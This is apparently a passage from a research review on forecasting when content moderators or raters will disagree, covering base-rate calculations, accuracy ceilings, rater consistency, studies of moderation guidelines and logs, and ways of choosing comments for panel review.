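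*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) describes an edition close to moderation, with datasets on offensive tweets, hate speech about Brexit, misogyny in Arabic tweets and abuse of chatbots. About 30 teams took part. The two best systems were trained on the pooled votes, but so were some of the worst. Systems that used information about the raters, or extra labels such as aggressiveness, generally did better. Two teams used Davani and colleagues' design with one output per rater, and they finished 20th and joint last. None of the seven best teams published a paper, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the choice between pooled and individual models.

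Comparisons within a single team are more informative than comparisons between teams because fewer other things differ. On the Brexit tweets, one team got better results by predicting each rater's label and averaging the predictions than by predicting the pooled votes. On the chatbot conversations, another team's results improved significantly when it gave its model a representation of each rater and of how the raters might influence one another.

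These two results bear on different questions because only the chatbot conversations had changing panels. Three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three people from a control group judged every Brexit tweet. Whenever the two groups were completely opposed, the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group did not. A rater's group clearly influenced the votes, but knowing the panel couldn't help to predict *which* tweets would divide it, because the panel never changed. Modelling the raters separately was only another way to forecast the same panel. The chatbot panels were drawn from eight raters, so there a model could also gain from knowing who was judging.

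The offensive-tweet dataset is closer to the toxicity dataset, with five votes per tweet from a pool of more than 800 people. Two teams used rater information on this dataset and finished sixth and joint seventh, their best results in the competition. They still trailed the three leading teams, at least two of which had trained their models on several tasks at once.

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues report that the top three teams in the 2025 competition all predicted each rater's labels first and then combined them. The winning team found that examples of a rater's past labels greatly improved its forecasts, while demographics made almost no difference. Ignatev and colleagues, who came second with a similar method, argued that training a model directly on the distribution of votes deserved more attention.

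However, two of the four datasets are poor guides to forecasting. The same four people labelled everything in them, and the best systems used the raters' written explanations for their labels, which a moderation team does not have before the vote.

The irony dataset is more like a large moderation team, with 506 raters and about five votes per item. One competing team used no information about the raters and tied with the overall winner for first place in predicting how the votes would divide. Both teams' forecasts of the share who saw irony were off by about 21 percentage points on average. Only the overall winner predicted individual labels significantly better than always guessing the most common answer, with an error rate of 28.9% compared with 31.6%. All the raters in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so this small advantage may not extend to new moderators.

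## How far the forecasts exceed guessing, and how good they could be

On the irony labels, only one team clearly did better than always guessing the most common answer. The equivalent baseline for forecasts of disagreement is to answer "high consensus" every time. That guess is right as often as the test comments have high consensus. If a paper doesn't report that share, a reader can calculate it from the other scores.

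### Recovering the base rate

Let *b* be the base rate, *A* the accuracy, *P* the precision and *R* the recall. A model with recall *R* correctly flags a share *Rb* of all comments. Only a share *P* of its flags are correct, so it flags *Rb*/*P* in total, and *Rb*/*P* − *Rb* of these are false alarms. It also misses *b* − *Rb* low-consensus comments. Together these make up all its errors:

1 − *A* = (*Rb*/*P* − *Rb*) + (*b* − *Rb*) = *b*(1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*),

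and therefore

*b* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*).

Koshy and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.6154, a precision of 0.5101 and a recall of 0.4560 for the rater-blind forecast on Rule 2. The formula gives 0.3846/0.9819, or 39%. The table shows the results for all five of their forecasts. The accuracy and the share of low-consensus comments flagged come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from its published figures.

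| Task | Forecast | Base rate | Accuracy if never flagging | Actual accuracy | Low-consensus comments flagged | Other comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rater-blind | 32.2% | 67.8% | 70.0% | 43% | 17% |
| Toxicity | Rater-aware | 33.0% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 45% | 13% |
| Rule 2 | Rater-blind | 39.2% | 60.8% | 61.5% | 46% | 28% |
| Rule 2 | Rater-aware | 39.1% | 60.9% | 60.3% | 42% | 28% |
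| Rule 2 | Human | 39.2% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 40% | 24% |

On Rule 2, the human forecasters beat the policy of never flagging by 1.3 percentage points, and the rater-blind model beat it by 0.7. The rater-aware model did slightly worse than never flagging.

For toxicity, Koshy and colleagues state that 30% of comments were low-consensus, but their scores imply 32% to 33%. The formula behind that range seems sound, because applying it to the model's predictions of individual ratings gives 29% toxic, which matches the share they state. The two toxicity forecasts also cover the same comments, so they should imply the same base rate. The discrepancy affects the conclusion because, at a base rate of 30%, never flagging a comment would be right 70% of the time, exactly as often as the rater-blind forecast. At 32%, that forecast is about two points better than never flagging. The rater-aware forecast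 beats guessing in either case, by three to six points.

### Why the ranking can still be useful

A forecast can be no more accurate than guessing and still carry information. The last two columns of the table show this for Rule 2. Random flagging would flag low-consensus comments and the rest at the same rate, but all three forecasts flagged low-consensus comments noticeably more often.

Accuracy can miss a forecaster's ability to rank comments by risk, because flagging a comment improves expected accuracy only if a low-consensus vote is more likely than not. Suppose that 500 comments each have a 45% chance of a low-consensus vote and another 500 each have a 25% chance. No comment reaches 50%, so the most accurate policy is to flag nothing, which is right 65% of the time. But a forecaster who can tell the two groups apart could send the riskier 500 to a panel and catch 225 of the 350 low-consensus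 comments, or 64%, while choosing 500 at random would catch about half.

The AUROC in this example is 0.61, close to the 0.63 that the rater-blind model reached on Rule 2. With 200 test comments, 0.63 is about three standard errors above chance, so the ranking very probably contains some information. But the information is weak, and a team with time to review only a few comments would still find many unanimous ones among them.

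### The ceiling set by who is drawn

These scores look less poor beside what a perfect forecaster could achieve. Imagine someone who knows exactly what share *p* of all possible raters would remove each comment. Chance still decides which of those raters end up on the panel. For a panel of five, the chance of a 3–2 vote is again 10*p*²(1 − *p*)². For a panel of six, as in the Rule 2 test, the chance of a 4–2 or 3–3 vote is

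15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*³(1 − *p*)³ + 15*p*²(1 − *p*)⁴.

| Share who would remove | Five raters: chance of low consensus | Five raters: best accuracy | Six raters: chance of low consensus | Six raters: best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 62.5% | 0.78 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 58% | 0.73 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.57 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 74% | 0.34 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 92% | 0.11 | 89% |

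When *p* is 0.3, the best forecast for a panel of five is "high consensus", and it is wrong 44% of the time. A comment that splits raters evenly still produces a 4–1 or 5–0 vote on more than a third of panels. No model can eliminate these errors without information about who is on the panel.

The ceiling for a whole dataset depends on how common each value of *p* is, which nobody knows exactly. If every value between 0 and 1 were equally common, all six possible vote counts on a panel of five would be equally likely. Two of the six are 3–2 splits, so the base rate would be 33%. A forecaster who knew every *p* would be right 72% of the time, only five points better than never flagging, with an AUROC of 0.78. These results are the same if low values of *p* are more common, in proportion to 1 − *p*. A third of all votes would then be for removal, close to the 29% of toxic ratings in Koshy and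 colleagues' data. Their rater-blind forecast reached 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.69, so its AUROC may have been about two thirds of the way from that of a random ranking (0.5) to the best possible.

The Rule 2 forecasts had more room to improve. With six raters and the same even spread of *p*, the base rate is 43%, the best possible accuracy is 74% and the best possible AUROC is 0.82. The rater-blind model reached 62% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.63. The higher base rate for Rule 2 is no evidence that the rule divides people more than toxicity does, because in this calculation, moving from five raters to six and counting 4–2 votes as low-consensus raises the base rate from 33% to 43% without any change in the comments.

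A different mix of comments would change the ceiling, but only within limits. With a base rate of one third and panels of five, the easiest dataset to predict would contain only comments on which everyone agrees and comments that divide raters exactly in half. The best rater-blind accuracy would then be 80% and the best AUROC 0.85. If every comment had the same *p*, no ranking could beat chance.

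All these figures are for panels drawn from a large pool of raters. Small moderation teams are easier to forecast. If a team of ten is divided five against five, a random panel of five of its members will split 3–2 with probability 0.79, compared with 0.625 for a large pool. If the team has five members and all of them vote, choosing the panel involves no chance.

### How knowing the panel can beat the ceiling

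A rater-aware forecaster can exceed the ceiling on rater-blind accuracy because they know which raters were drawn for the panel. If a forum's moderators are evenly divided between those who always remove "Marxist" comments and those who always keep them, a rater-blind forecaster can be right about at most 62.5% of panels. A forecaster who knows the panel's members can count how many come from each side and always be right.

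Knowing who is on the panel helps less when individual moderators are less predictable. If the strict moderators remove these comments 90% of the time and the lenient ones 10% of the time, *p* is still 0.5 and the rater-blind limit 62.5%. A panel of three strict and two lenient moderators now splits 3–2 with probability 0.84, a four-to-one panel with probability 0.31, and an all-strict or all-lenient panel with probability 0.08. Knowing the panel raises the best possible accuracy to 80%. If every moderator tossed a coin, knowing the panel would not improve accuracy.

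*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, lasting differences between annotators, and patterns in how particular annotators agree or disagree with each other. In its case study, most of the disagreement came from the last two. That is encouraging for rater-aware forecasts, although one case study can't establish how common the pattern is. Koshy and colleagues' rater-aware accuracy of 73.4% on toxicity is slightly above the illustrative 72% ceiling, but the true mix of comments is too uncertain to say that the forecast exceeded the actual ceiling.

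### Raters who disagree with themselves

Even someone who knew every moderator's views would face another limit, because people don't always give the same answer twice. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label the same items two weeks apart. The items included 50 tweets to judge for offensiveness, chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them. The crowdworkers repeated their own answers 74.4% of the time, only a little more often than two different crowdworkers gave the same answer (68.3%).

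Across all four tasks in the study, even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their answers, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so a few careless workers don't explain this result. The problem also extends beyond judgments of offensiveness. People repeated only 80.5% of their answers when deciding whether an expression in a text referred to something, a task that researchers usually consider objective.

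Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, offer a way to separate such wavering from settled differences of opinion. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if asked about the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. Let *f* be the chance that a given vote differs from the primary label. For yes/no votes, two answers by the same person differ when exactly one of them is such a slip, so the rate of self-disagreement is

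*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

Their main dataset contains 1.8 million online comments that raters judged for toxicity, including 100,696 repeat labels. Since few raters judged any one comment several times, the researchers grouped comments by the share of toxic votes and estimated *f* for each group. Where 55% to 60% of votes were "toxic", raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes *f* about 0.18. The method then corrects the observed share *p* to

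*p*\* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*).

If everyone voted according to a settled view, a 60–40 vote would become about 65–35. The disagreement score would fall only from 0.48 to 0.45, so most of the disagreement on these comments would remain.

In terms of disagreement, the same model is *D* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*D*\*, where *D* is the observed disagreement between two raters and *D*\* is the disagreement between their primary labels. Abercrombie and colleagues' figures for offensiveness give a very different result. With observed disagreement of 31.7% and self-disagreement (*r*) of 25.6%, *D*\* is only about 12%. This estimate is very rough because it comes from 16 people and 50 tweets. Memory may account for some of the contrast, since raters who remember an earlier answer look more consistent than they are. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the time between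 rounds grew.

Wavering also limits how accurate a forecast can be. Suppose a forecaster knows every rater's primary label, but each vote has a 15% chance of differing from it, about the rate estimated from the offensiveness figures. Five raters with the same primary label would still split 3–2 about 16% of the time. If their primary labels divided 3–2, their votes would split 3–2 about 78% of the time.

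### What the deconvolution does to reported scores

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues used their method to test classifiers that predict verdicts rather than how raters split. They built an "oracle" that always gives the majority's verdict, then scored it against each rater's estimated primary label. The oracle is perfect against the majority vote by definition, but against individuals it had a precision of 0.774, a recall of 0.494 and an AUROC of 0.734. Without the correction for raters' inconsistency, the AUROC was 0.697, so removing the estimated noise closed only a small part of the gap to a perfect score. For an actual toxicity model, the AUROC fell from 0.973 against majority verdicts to 0.726 against primary labels.

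The oracle's accuracy is the highest any classifier could achieve, but its scores on the other measures are not, although Gordon, Zhou and colleagues describe them all that way. The oracle outputs only yes or no, so a model that ranked comments by the share of raters who find them toxic could have a higher AUROC. A model that labels every comment toxic would have a recall of 1, and the actual model's recall, 0.499, was slightly above the oracle's.

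The researchers tested the correction on 577 comments that some raters had labeled three or more times, treating each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. Applied to a single label per person, the correction moved accuracy 27% of the way toward the value calculated from the repeated answers, and AUROC 36% of the way.

For datasets without repeat labels, the paper estimates *f* from how well a model can predict each rater's votes from other people's. This substitute can be badly off. For ratings of adult web pages, the estimate of *f* was 5% using repeat labels and 23% using the substitute. A moderation team that wants to know how consistent its members are should therefore ask them to judge some old comments again.

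Asking raters to judge the same item again measures how often they change their answers, but it may not show why. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that raters who disagree with each other but not with themselves hold different perspectives, while items that produce both kinds of disagreement are ambiguous or difficult. They then asked two researchers to label each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.26 for offensiveness), and their labels did not explain the raters' patterns of agreement.

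### How a small panel blurs the target

A test also depends on how well the panel's votes represent the wider group. In the illustration where every *p* is equally common, if a panel of five splits 3–2 on a comment, a new panel of five would split 3–2 on it only 48% of the time, compared with 33% for a comment picked at random. So more than half of the comments in the low-consensus group would leave it if different people had voted.

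Smaller panels make the problem worse. If each comment has only two votes and any difference counts as a split, the base rate is still 33%, but the best possible AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.69. A score of 0.69 would be the best possible on pairs of votes but mediocre on panels of five, so readers should be careful when comparing AUROCs from datasets with different numbers of raters.

Having few votes per comment also makes the best possible accuracy look higher than it is. If a share *p* of all raters would vote yes on a comment, the lowest possible error rate when predicting one random rater's vote is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Using the observed share of yes votes in place of *p* makes this minimum too low on average. For a comment that divides raters evenly, the true minimum is 50%, but the average estimate is 25% with three raters, 31% with five and 38% with ten. Someone who used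 the three-rater figure would wrongly conclude that a better model could halve the error.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the share of one classifier's errors that no model could avoid on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, with about 3.4 raters per comment. The estimates ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The highest figure is impossible, since it implies that the classifier made fewer errors than the minimum. The paper's only firm claim is that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable. It also finds a similar pattern for offensiveness and irony.

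Inoshita also warns against using the same votes to estimate the ceiling and to score the model, because the ceiling would then fit chance variation in those votes. His method splits each item's raters into two groups, one for each purpose, which leaves even fewer votes per estimate.

### How many raters an evaluation needs

More votes per comment make the target clearer, but each additional vote usually helps less. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured this on three collections of dialogue that three people had labelled for emotion. They hid one person's label and predicted it from none, one or both of the others. On the first collection, knowing one label multiplied the probability forecast for the correct answer by about 1.8 (a geometric average), and knowing the second multiplied it by about 1.25 again. On the other two collections, the improvement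 from the second label was also about a third of the improvement from the first, measured in log probability.

If gains diminish like this, the best use of a fixed budget is to put each new vote where it will add the most. Wen and colleagues found that allocating votes by predicted gain worked better than allocating them evenly in two of their collections but not in the third. Their results concern emotions, so the size of the gains may differ for moderation rules.

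To study how many human judgements are needed to test a model, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between two models. They fixed the total number of judgements, which a researcher can use to cover more items or to have more raters per item. For every dataset they tried, 1,000 judgements or fewer were enough to distinguish the models on at least one measure. The successful design that needed the fewest judgements almost always had more than ten raters per item, while common practice is three to five.

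The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depends on what the test measures. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that adding items helps most when a model only has to match the majority vote, while adding raters helps most when it has to match the full range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item on more items.

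These studies treated each rating as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. A strict rater who judges 20 comments affects all 20 results. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by resampling whole batches of comments together with the raters who judged them. One of their datasets was the toxicity collection that Koshy and colleagues used.

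It took many more ratings to distinguish a model that perfectly reproduced human ratings from one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. Comparing the models by majority-vote accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500, still with one rater per comment. Comparing them by the average gap between predicted and actual shares took 1,000 ratings instead of 500, and 20 raters per comment instead of 9. On a collection of chatbot conversations that every rater had judged, the best number of raters for the same measure rose from 40 to 100. Distinguishing models that differ less would take more data.

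None of these simulations tested forecasts of disagreement, so their numbers are only a rough guide. Forecasting the share of votes to remove is most similar to the comparisons that used the full range of opinion, which suggests that a test of such forecasts needs at least ten or twenty raters per comment. If raters are evenly divided on a comment, the observed share has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters, 11 with twenty, and 5 with a hundred.

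For a fixed number of votes, more raters per comment mean fewer comments. The Rule 2 test used about 2,000 votes, ten on each comment, and had too few comments to distinguish the forecasts. Spreading the same votes over 1,000 comments, with two raters each, would have covered more cases but made the forecasts' target much noisier.

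## Whether results from toxicity ratings hold for written rules and working moderators

Most of the evidence on predicting disagreement comes from crowdworkers who rated comments for toxicity or offensiveness. Moderators, by contrast, apply a written rule, know their forum, and mostly see comments that a user or a filter has already flagged. Any of these differences could change how often raters disagree and on which comments. Koshy and colleagues' forecasts were worse for a written rule than for toxicity ratings, but the people applying the rule were still crowdworkers.

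### Personal opinions and written rules

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own opinions, so the labels record a range of views. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply a guideline, so the labels should reflect a single view whether or not the raters share it. Moderation is prescriptive, but the toxicity survey behind many of the results so far was closer to descriptive because it never clearly defined "toxic".

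Disagreement among raters in descriptive data may be a real difference of opinion, which is what the researcher wanted to record. In prescriptive data, it means that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline doesn't settle the case.

To measure how instructions affect agreement, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 raters. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and one with only a short definition.

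| Instructions | Pairs of raters who disagreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 26.1% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 27.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 6.3% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement, but the short definition removed none. Raters given the short definition disagreed about much the same tweets as raters who gave their opinions, so they probably fell back on their own views.

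Results from toxicity ratings may therefore transfer fairly well to a forum whose rule is a single sentence. If moderators follow detailed guidelines, a toxicity model may predict many disagreements that don't happen. Röttger and colleagues don't report whether the few disagreements that remained under detailed guidelines were about the same tweets. A forecaster would need to know that, because it is much easier to adjust a model for a lower rate of disagreement than for a different set of contentious comments.

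The Rule 2 raters often disagreed even though they had a short version of the forum's guidelines. About 39% of their panels of six split 4–2 or 3–3. At least 8 of the 15 pairs of raters disagree in such a panel, so at least 0.39 × 8/15, or 21%, of all pairs must have disagreed. That is more than three times the rate under Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines. Part of the gap is due to the comments, which came from a moderation log and many of which were probably borderline. "Rude" may also be harder to define than "hate speech".

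### Where a detailed policy still divides its readers

No set of guidelines settles every case, not even the 300 pages that Facebook's moderators were using in 2021. Knowing which clause each rater relied on would help find the gaps, but raters normally record only their labels, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out. If two moderators disagree over "Marxist", we can't tell from their votes whether they read the comment differently or applied different parts of the guidance.

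In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected this information from language models. They gave the models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky as 177 separate rules. For posts that Bluesky had already moderated, they asked each model for a label, a short justification and the policy passages that supported it. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' instructions, so the researchers reconstructed some details from other documents.

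Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label. When they did, they also cited similar rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. When their labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. The different labels themselves explain part of that drop, because a model that labels a post "rude" will naturally cite a rule about rudeness.

The posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe are more informative. Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude", while Qwen cited the exceptions. Both models were given the same policy, but they disagreed about whether the post fell under the rule or an exception to it. Moderators might disagree about "Marxist" in a similar way if one relies on the guidance against criticizing a person and another relies on the list of insults, which includes no political labels.

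Two of the researchers then judged which model had handled each disputed post better. On posts that one model called rude and the other safe, they agreed 60% of the time about which model had supported its decision better. Even with the relevant clauses identified, they agreed only 40% of the time about which decision was better.

This is still indirect evidence about people, because a model's written justification may not reflect what produced its label, and Majumdar and colleagues did not ask human raters to cite rules. A moderation team could easily collect such citations by adding a menu of clauses to its voting form. The menu might not need to be very long, since 40% of the rules were never cited by either model.

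### How often working moderators disagree

Koshy and colleagues knew of only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators disagree with each other. Before working on Venire, Koshy had led one of them, *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023). In that study, four of the forum's 19 moderators judged 134 old comments, with two moderators per comment.

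The paper reports a disagreement rate of 14% in its results and 16% in its discussion, and the later Venire paper reports both 13% and 16%. These discrepancies matter little, because the gap between 13% and 16% is only about four of the 134 comments, and the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

The moderators disagreed with the forum's original decision more often, 26% of the time. Some of this gap may be due to how the researchers chose the comments, because they selected many of them by their original outcome. If a moderator had removed a harmless comment in haste, two colleagues reviewing it later would agree with each other but not with the removal. Selecting comments by outcome can include more of these mistakes than a random sample would. The original moderator may also have known something the survey left out, such as the commenter's record.

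The other audit, by Lucas and colleagues (2019), covered a different large discussion forum on Reddit. According to the Venire paper, its moderators disagreed on 23% of the 222 comments that two of them had judged, with a kappa of 0.46. They disagreed with the original decisions 28% of the time. The Venire paper gives a sample of 134 comments for the 28% figure and 798 for the r/ChangeMyView figure of 26%, but these sample sizes appear to be swapped. The r/ChangeMyView audit had 134 comments, and 798 comments plus 222 second judgements add up to the 1,020 labels that the paper lists beside the 798.

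Lucas and colleagues' moderators disagreed at a rate of 23%, close to the 26% among Röttger and colleagues' opinion-givers, but the moderators' kappa is more than twice as high. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The published figures imply a chance rate of about 43% for the moderators and 33% for the opinion-givers, because the moderators' votes were more evenly divided between the two answers. The same rate of disagreement can therefore produce a respectable or a poor kappa, depending on the mix of comments.

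Moderators seem to disagree less than toxicity raters. In Gordon and colleagues' toxicity data, two random raters disagreed more than a third of the time. In the r/ChangeMyView study, where moderators and ordinary users of the forum judged the same comments, pairs of users disagreed 28% of the time and pairs of moderators 14%. But the users had not yet seen the rules and were saying what they would do, so the comparison does not separate the effect of being a moderator from the effect of applying a rule.

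After seeing the rules, the users judged the comments again and found violations much more often, at a rate generally closer to the moderators' actual removal rate. But their judgements of individual comments matched the moderators' decisions only slightly better than before, and the improvement could have been due to chance. Reading the rules apparently made users stricter without teaching them which comments the moderators would remove.

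The rate of disagreement also depended on the rule. Based on the study's counts, pairs of users took opposite sides on 43% of the comments reported under Rule 1, which requires a reply to challenge the original post, compared with 37% for Rule 2, on rudeness, and 15% for Rule 4, on the points users award when a reply changes their mind. A team that tests a forecast on one rule can't assume it will work equally well on the others.

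Experience with moderation does not seem to make raters agree when they have no shared rule. In *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five experts and a larger group of crowdworkers whether each of 225 comments needed moderation. The experts had professional or research experience of moderating, and some moderated r/ChangeMyView. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.055. The crowdworkers' kappa ranged from −0.095 to 0.221 across batches of comments.

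The question was much broader than whether a comment broke a rule. Raters could also want a moderator to step in to keep a discussion on topic or to help someone improve an argument, and the experts differed over which of these goals mattered most. The results therefore don't mean that experts would disagree as often over Rule 2, but they do suggest that having the same rules contributed substantially to moderators' agreement in the audits.

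Vecchi and colleagues' results also suggest that forecasts made for one group may not hold for another. The experts flagged fewer than 30% of the comments, while some crowdworkers flagged up to 90%. A model trained on the crowdworkers would learn thresholds that the experts don't share. The raters' attitudes and experience of online discussion helped explain the differences in flagging.

### Disputes in moderation logs

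The audits covered only a few hundred comments. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger record of moderators' everyday work, nearly 4.3 million approvals and removals from the logs of 24 subreddits over the five years to November 2022. It counts a case as disputed, or in the "gray area", if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. Bots count as moderators and took 44% of the actions.

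Disputed cases account for 13.5% of all actions. The paper describes this as one in seven cases, but each disputed case contains at least two actions, so the 578,251 actions in disputes belong to at most about 289,000 cases, or 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs.

Most of these disputes are between a bot and a person, not between two people. In 87% of the sequences, a bot acted first and a human acted last, and in 93% of those, the human restored a comment right after the bot removed it. Only 8% of sequences both began and ended with a human. In one case, a bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". Any panel of moderators would presumably restore that comment unanimously. A model trained to predict all the disputes in these logs would mostly learn to predict when keyword filters make mistakes.

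The stated reasons are closer to what we would expect from subjective rules. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, while formatting rules accounted for about 11% of undisputed cases. However, only about 594,000 comments had a usable reason, and bots supplied some of those reasons.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct less experienced colleagues. It could also mean that newer moderators hesitate to overrule senior ones, in which case some of their disagreements would not appear in the logs. The difference is also small for people who may have moderated for years.

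### Deciding a disputed case and forecasting a dispute

Alipour and colleagues then asked whether disputed comments are harder to judge from their text. They used a measure called pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI = log₂ *p*(final decision | text) − log₂ *p*(final decision).

The first probability comes from a classifier given the comment's text, and the second from how common that decision is overall. If half of all cases end in removal and the text raises the classifier's probability of the correct decision to 0.8, the score is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68. If the text lowers it to 0.2, the score is −1.32. A low score means that the text barely helps predict the decision or suggests the wrong one. One disputed comment, which began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!", scored −2.41 because it was removed and the classifier had put the probability of removal at only about 9%.

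They also gave six language models each comment, along with the subreddit's description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The sample contained 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. The table gives two of the models' macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for approvals and the F1 for removals. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5, and a model that gives one answer too often can score lower.

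| Cases | Text compared with undisputed human cases | Llama 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | baseline | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot | harder | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Disputed, humans only | harder | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | easier | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Llama 70B, the best model overall, did no better than chance on disputes among humans. But it also did poorly on undisputed human cases, scoring 0.61, so disagreement made an already hard task somewhat harder.

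Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently difficult and that better models may not be enough. The experiment can't show this, because neither the classifier nor the language models saw the rest of the thread. In context, the cheerful comment about being "on our way back up" may have obviously broken a rule. The language models also date from 2024 and 2025. The test also treats the last action as correct, although in a real dispute at least one moderator had decided the opposite.

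The undisputed cases with a bot are also a problem for this interpretation, because they were about as hard as the disputes among humans. Bots mostly remove comments, so this group probably consists largely of removals, and models that lean towards approval would do badly on it. Difficult text is therefore not a reliable sign of a dispute.

None of this tests whether a model can forecast disputes. Alipour and colleagues asked which decision finally stood, whereas forecasting a dispute means predicting whether a second moderator would disagree with the first. A model could fail completely at one task and succeed at the other. For example, if it gave a 50% chance of removal to every comment that divides moderators and 5% or 95% to every other comment, it would do no better than chance at predicting the final decisions on the divisive comments, but the 50% estimates would identify all of them.

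### What the logs leave out

Moderation logs are the obvious data for training a model to predict disagreement, but single labels are only one of their problems. A log records a dispute only if someone reviews the comment again. If a second moderator would disagree with 200 of 1,000 decisions but reviews only 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random, the log will contain about 20 disputes. The other 180 or so disagreements will be hidden among the roughly 980 decisions that appear undisputed. In practice, the reviewed decisions aren't a random sample. Commenters have a reason to appeal removals but not approvals, so a model may learn which decisions people complain about instead of which ones moderators disagree on.

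Disagreement also depends on how comments reach moderators. Majumdar and colleagues built a benchmark from Bluesky posts, and two of them independently labelled four samples of 1,000 posts under the same policy. They disagreed on 31 of the random posts and 163 of the posts that Bluesky had already moderated. They had clarified their guidelines after labelling the random posts, so vaguer instructions can't explain the increase. The base rate of disagreement would therefore be very different in a test on a moderation queue than in a test on everything that users post.

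A comment may stay up without having passed a review. Another sample contained 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones but had no label from Bluesky. The researchers judged 35% of them to be violations and disagreed about 120, nearly four times as many as among the random posts. A training set that treats all unmoderated posts as approved will contain many contentious posts whose label no moderator chose.

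Researchers sometimes remove the visible disagreements as well. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify which rule a comment breaks, using logs from Lemmy, a network of forums similar to Reddit. To keep the labels accurate, they excluded comments that moderators had removed and later reinstated. Their Reddit data included a removal only if a moderator had publicly cited the rule. Both choices make sense for identifying rules, but they leave out many of the cases needed to study disagreement.

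Finally, researchers can study only the teams that agree to take part or publish their logs. Koshy and colleagues approached 20 subreddits for their 2023 study, and only r/ChangeMyView agreed to everything they asked. The 24 subreddits that Alipour and colleagues studied had all chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial. Other teams may disagree more or less often, and about different things.

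## What a predicted split should be used for

How a team should handle a comment that will probably split its moderators depends on the team's aim. Some teams want to find unnoticed disagreements so they can discuss them. Others mainly want each decision to match what most of their moderators would have decided. A large platform may care more about avoiding serious mistakes, such as leaving up a threat. These aims call for extra review of different comments, and those are not always the most divisive ones.

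### Choosing which decisions get a second opinion

Koshy and colleagues used a simulation to compare several ways of choosing which comments to send to a panel. For each test comment in their toxicity data, they drew one of the five raters at random to make the first decision, treating "toxic" as a vote to remove. Each strategy then ranked the comments, and those at the top went to a panel, which added a second random vote and, if the first two differed, a third to break the tie. The researchers measured how often the final decision matched the majority of all five raters and how often the panel revealed a disagreement.

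Some strategies ranked comments at random or by predicted disagreement score. Another used the gap between the first rater's decision (1 for removing, 0 for keeping) and the share of raters that the model predicted would vote for removal. If the model predicted that 10% of raters would remove a comment, the gap was 0.9 when the first rater removed it and 0.1 when the first rater kept it.

Ranking by this gap worked best on both measures. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. Sending a random 30% would bring only about 30% of that improvement. Ranking by disagreement score revealed more disagreements than random selection but did not seem to make decisions more consistent.

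Suppose a share *q* of moderators hold the majority view of a comment. One moderator decides that way with probability *q*, and a panel of three does so with probability *q*²(3 − 2*q*).

| Share holding the majority view | One moderator matches it | Panel of three matches it |
|---|---|---|
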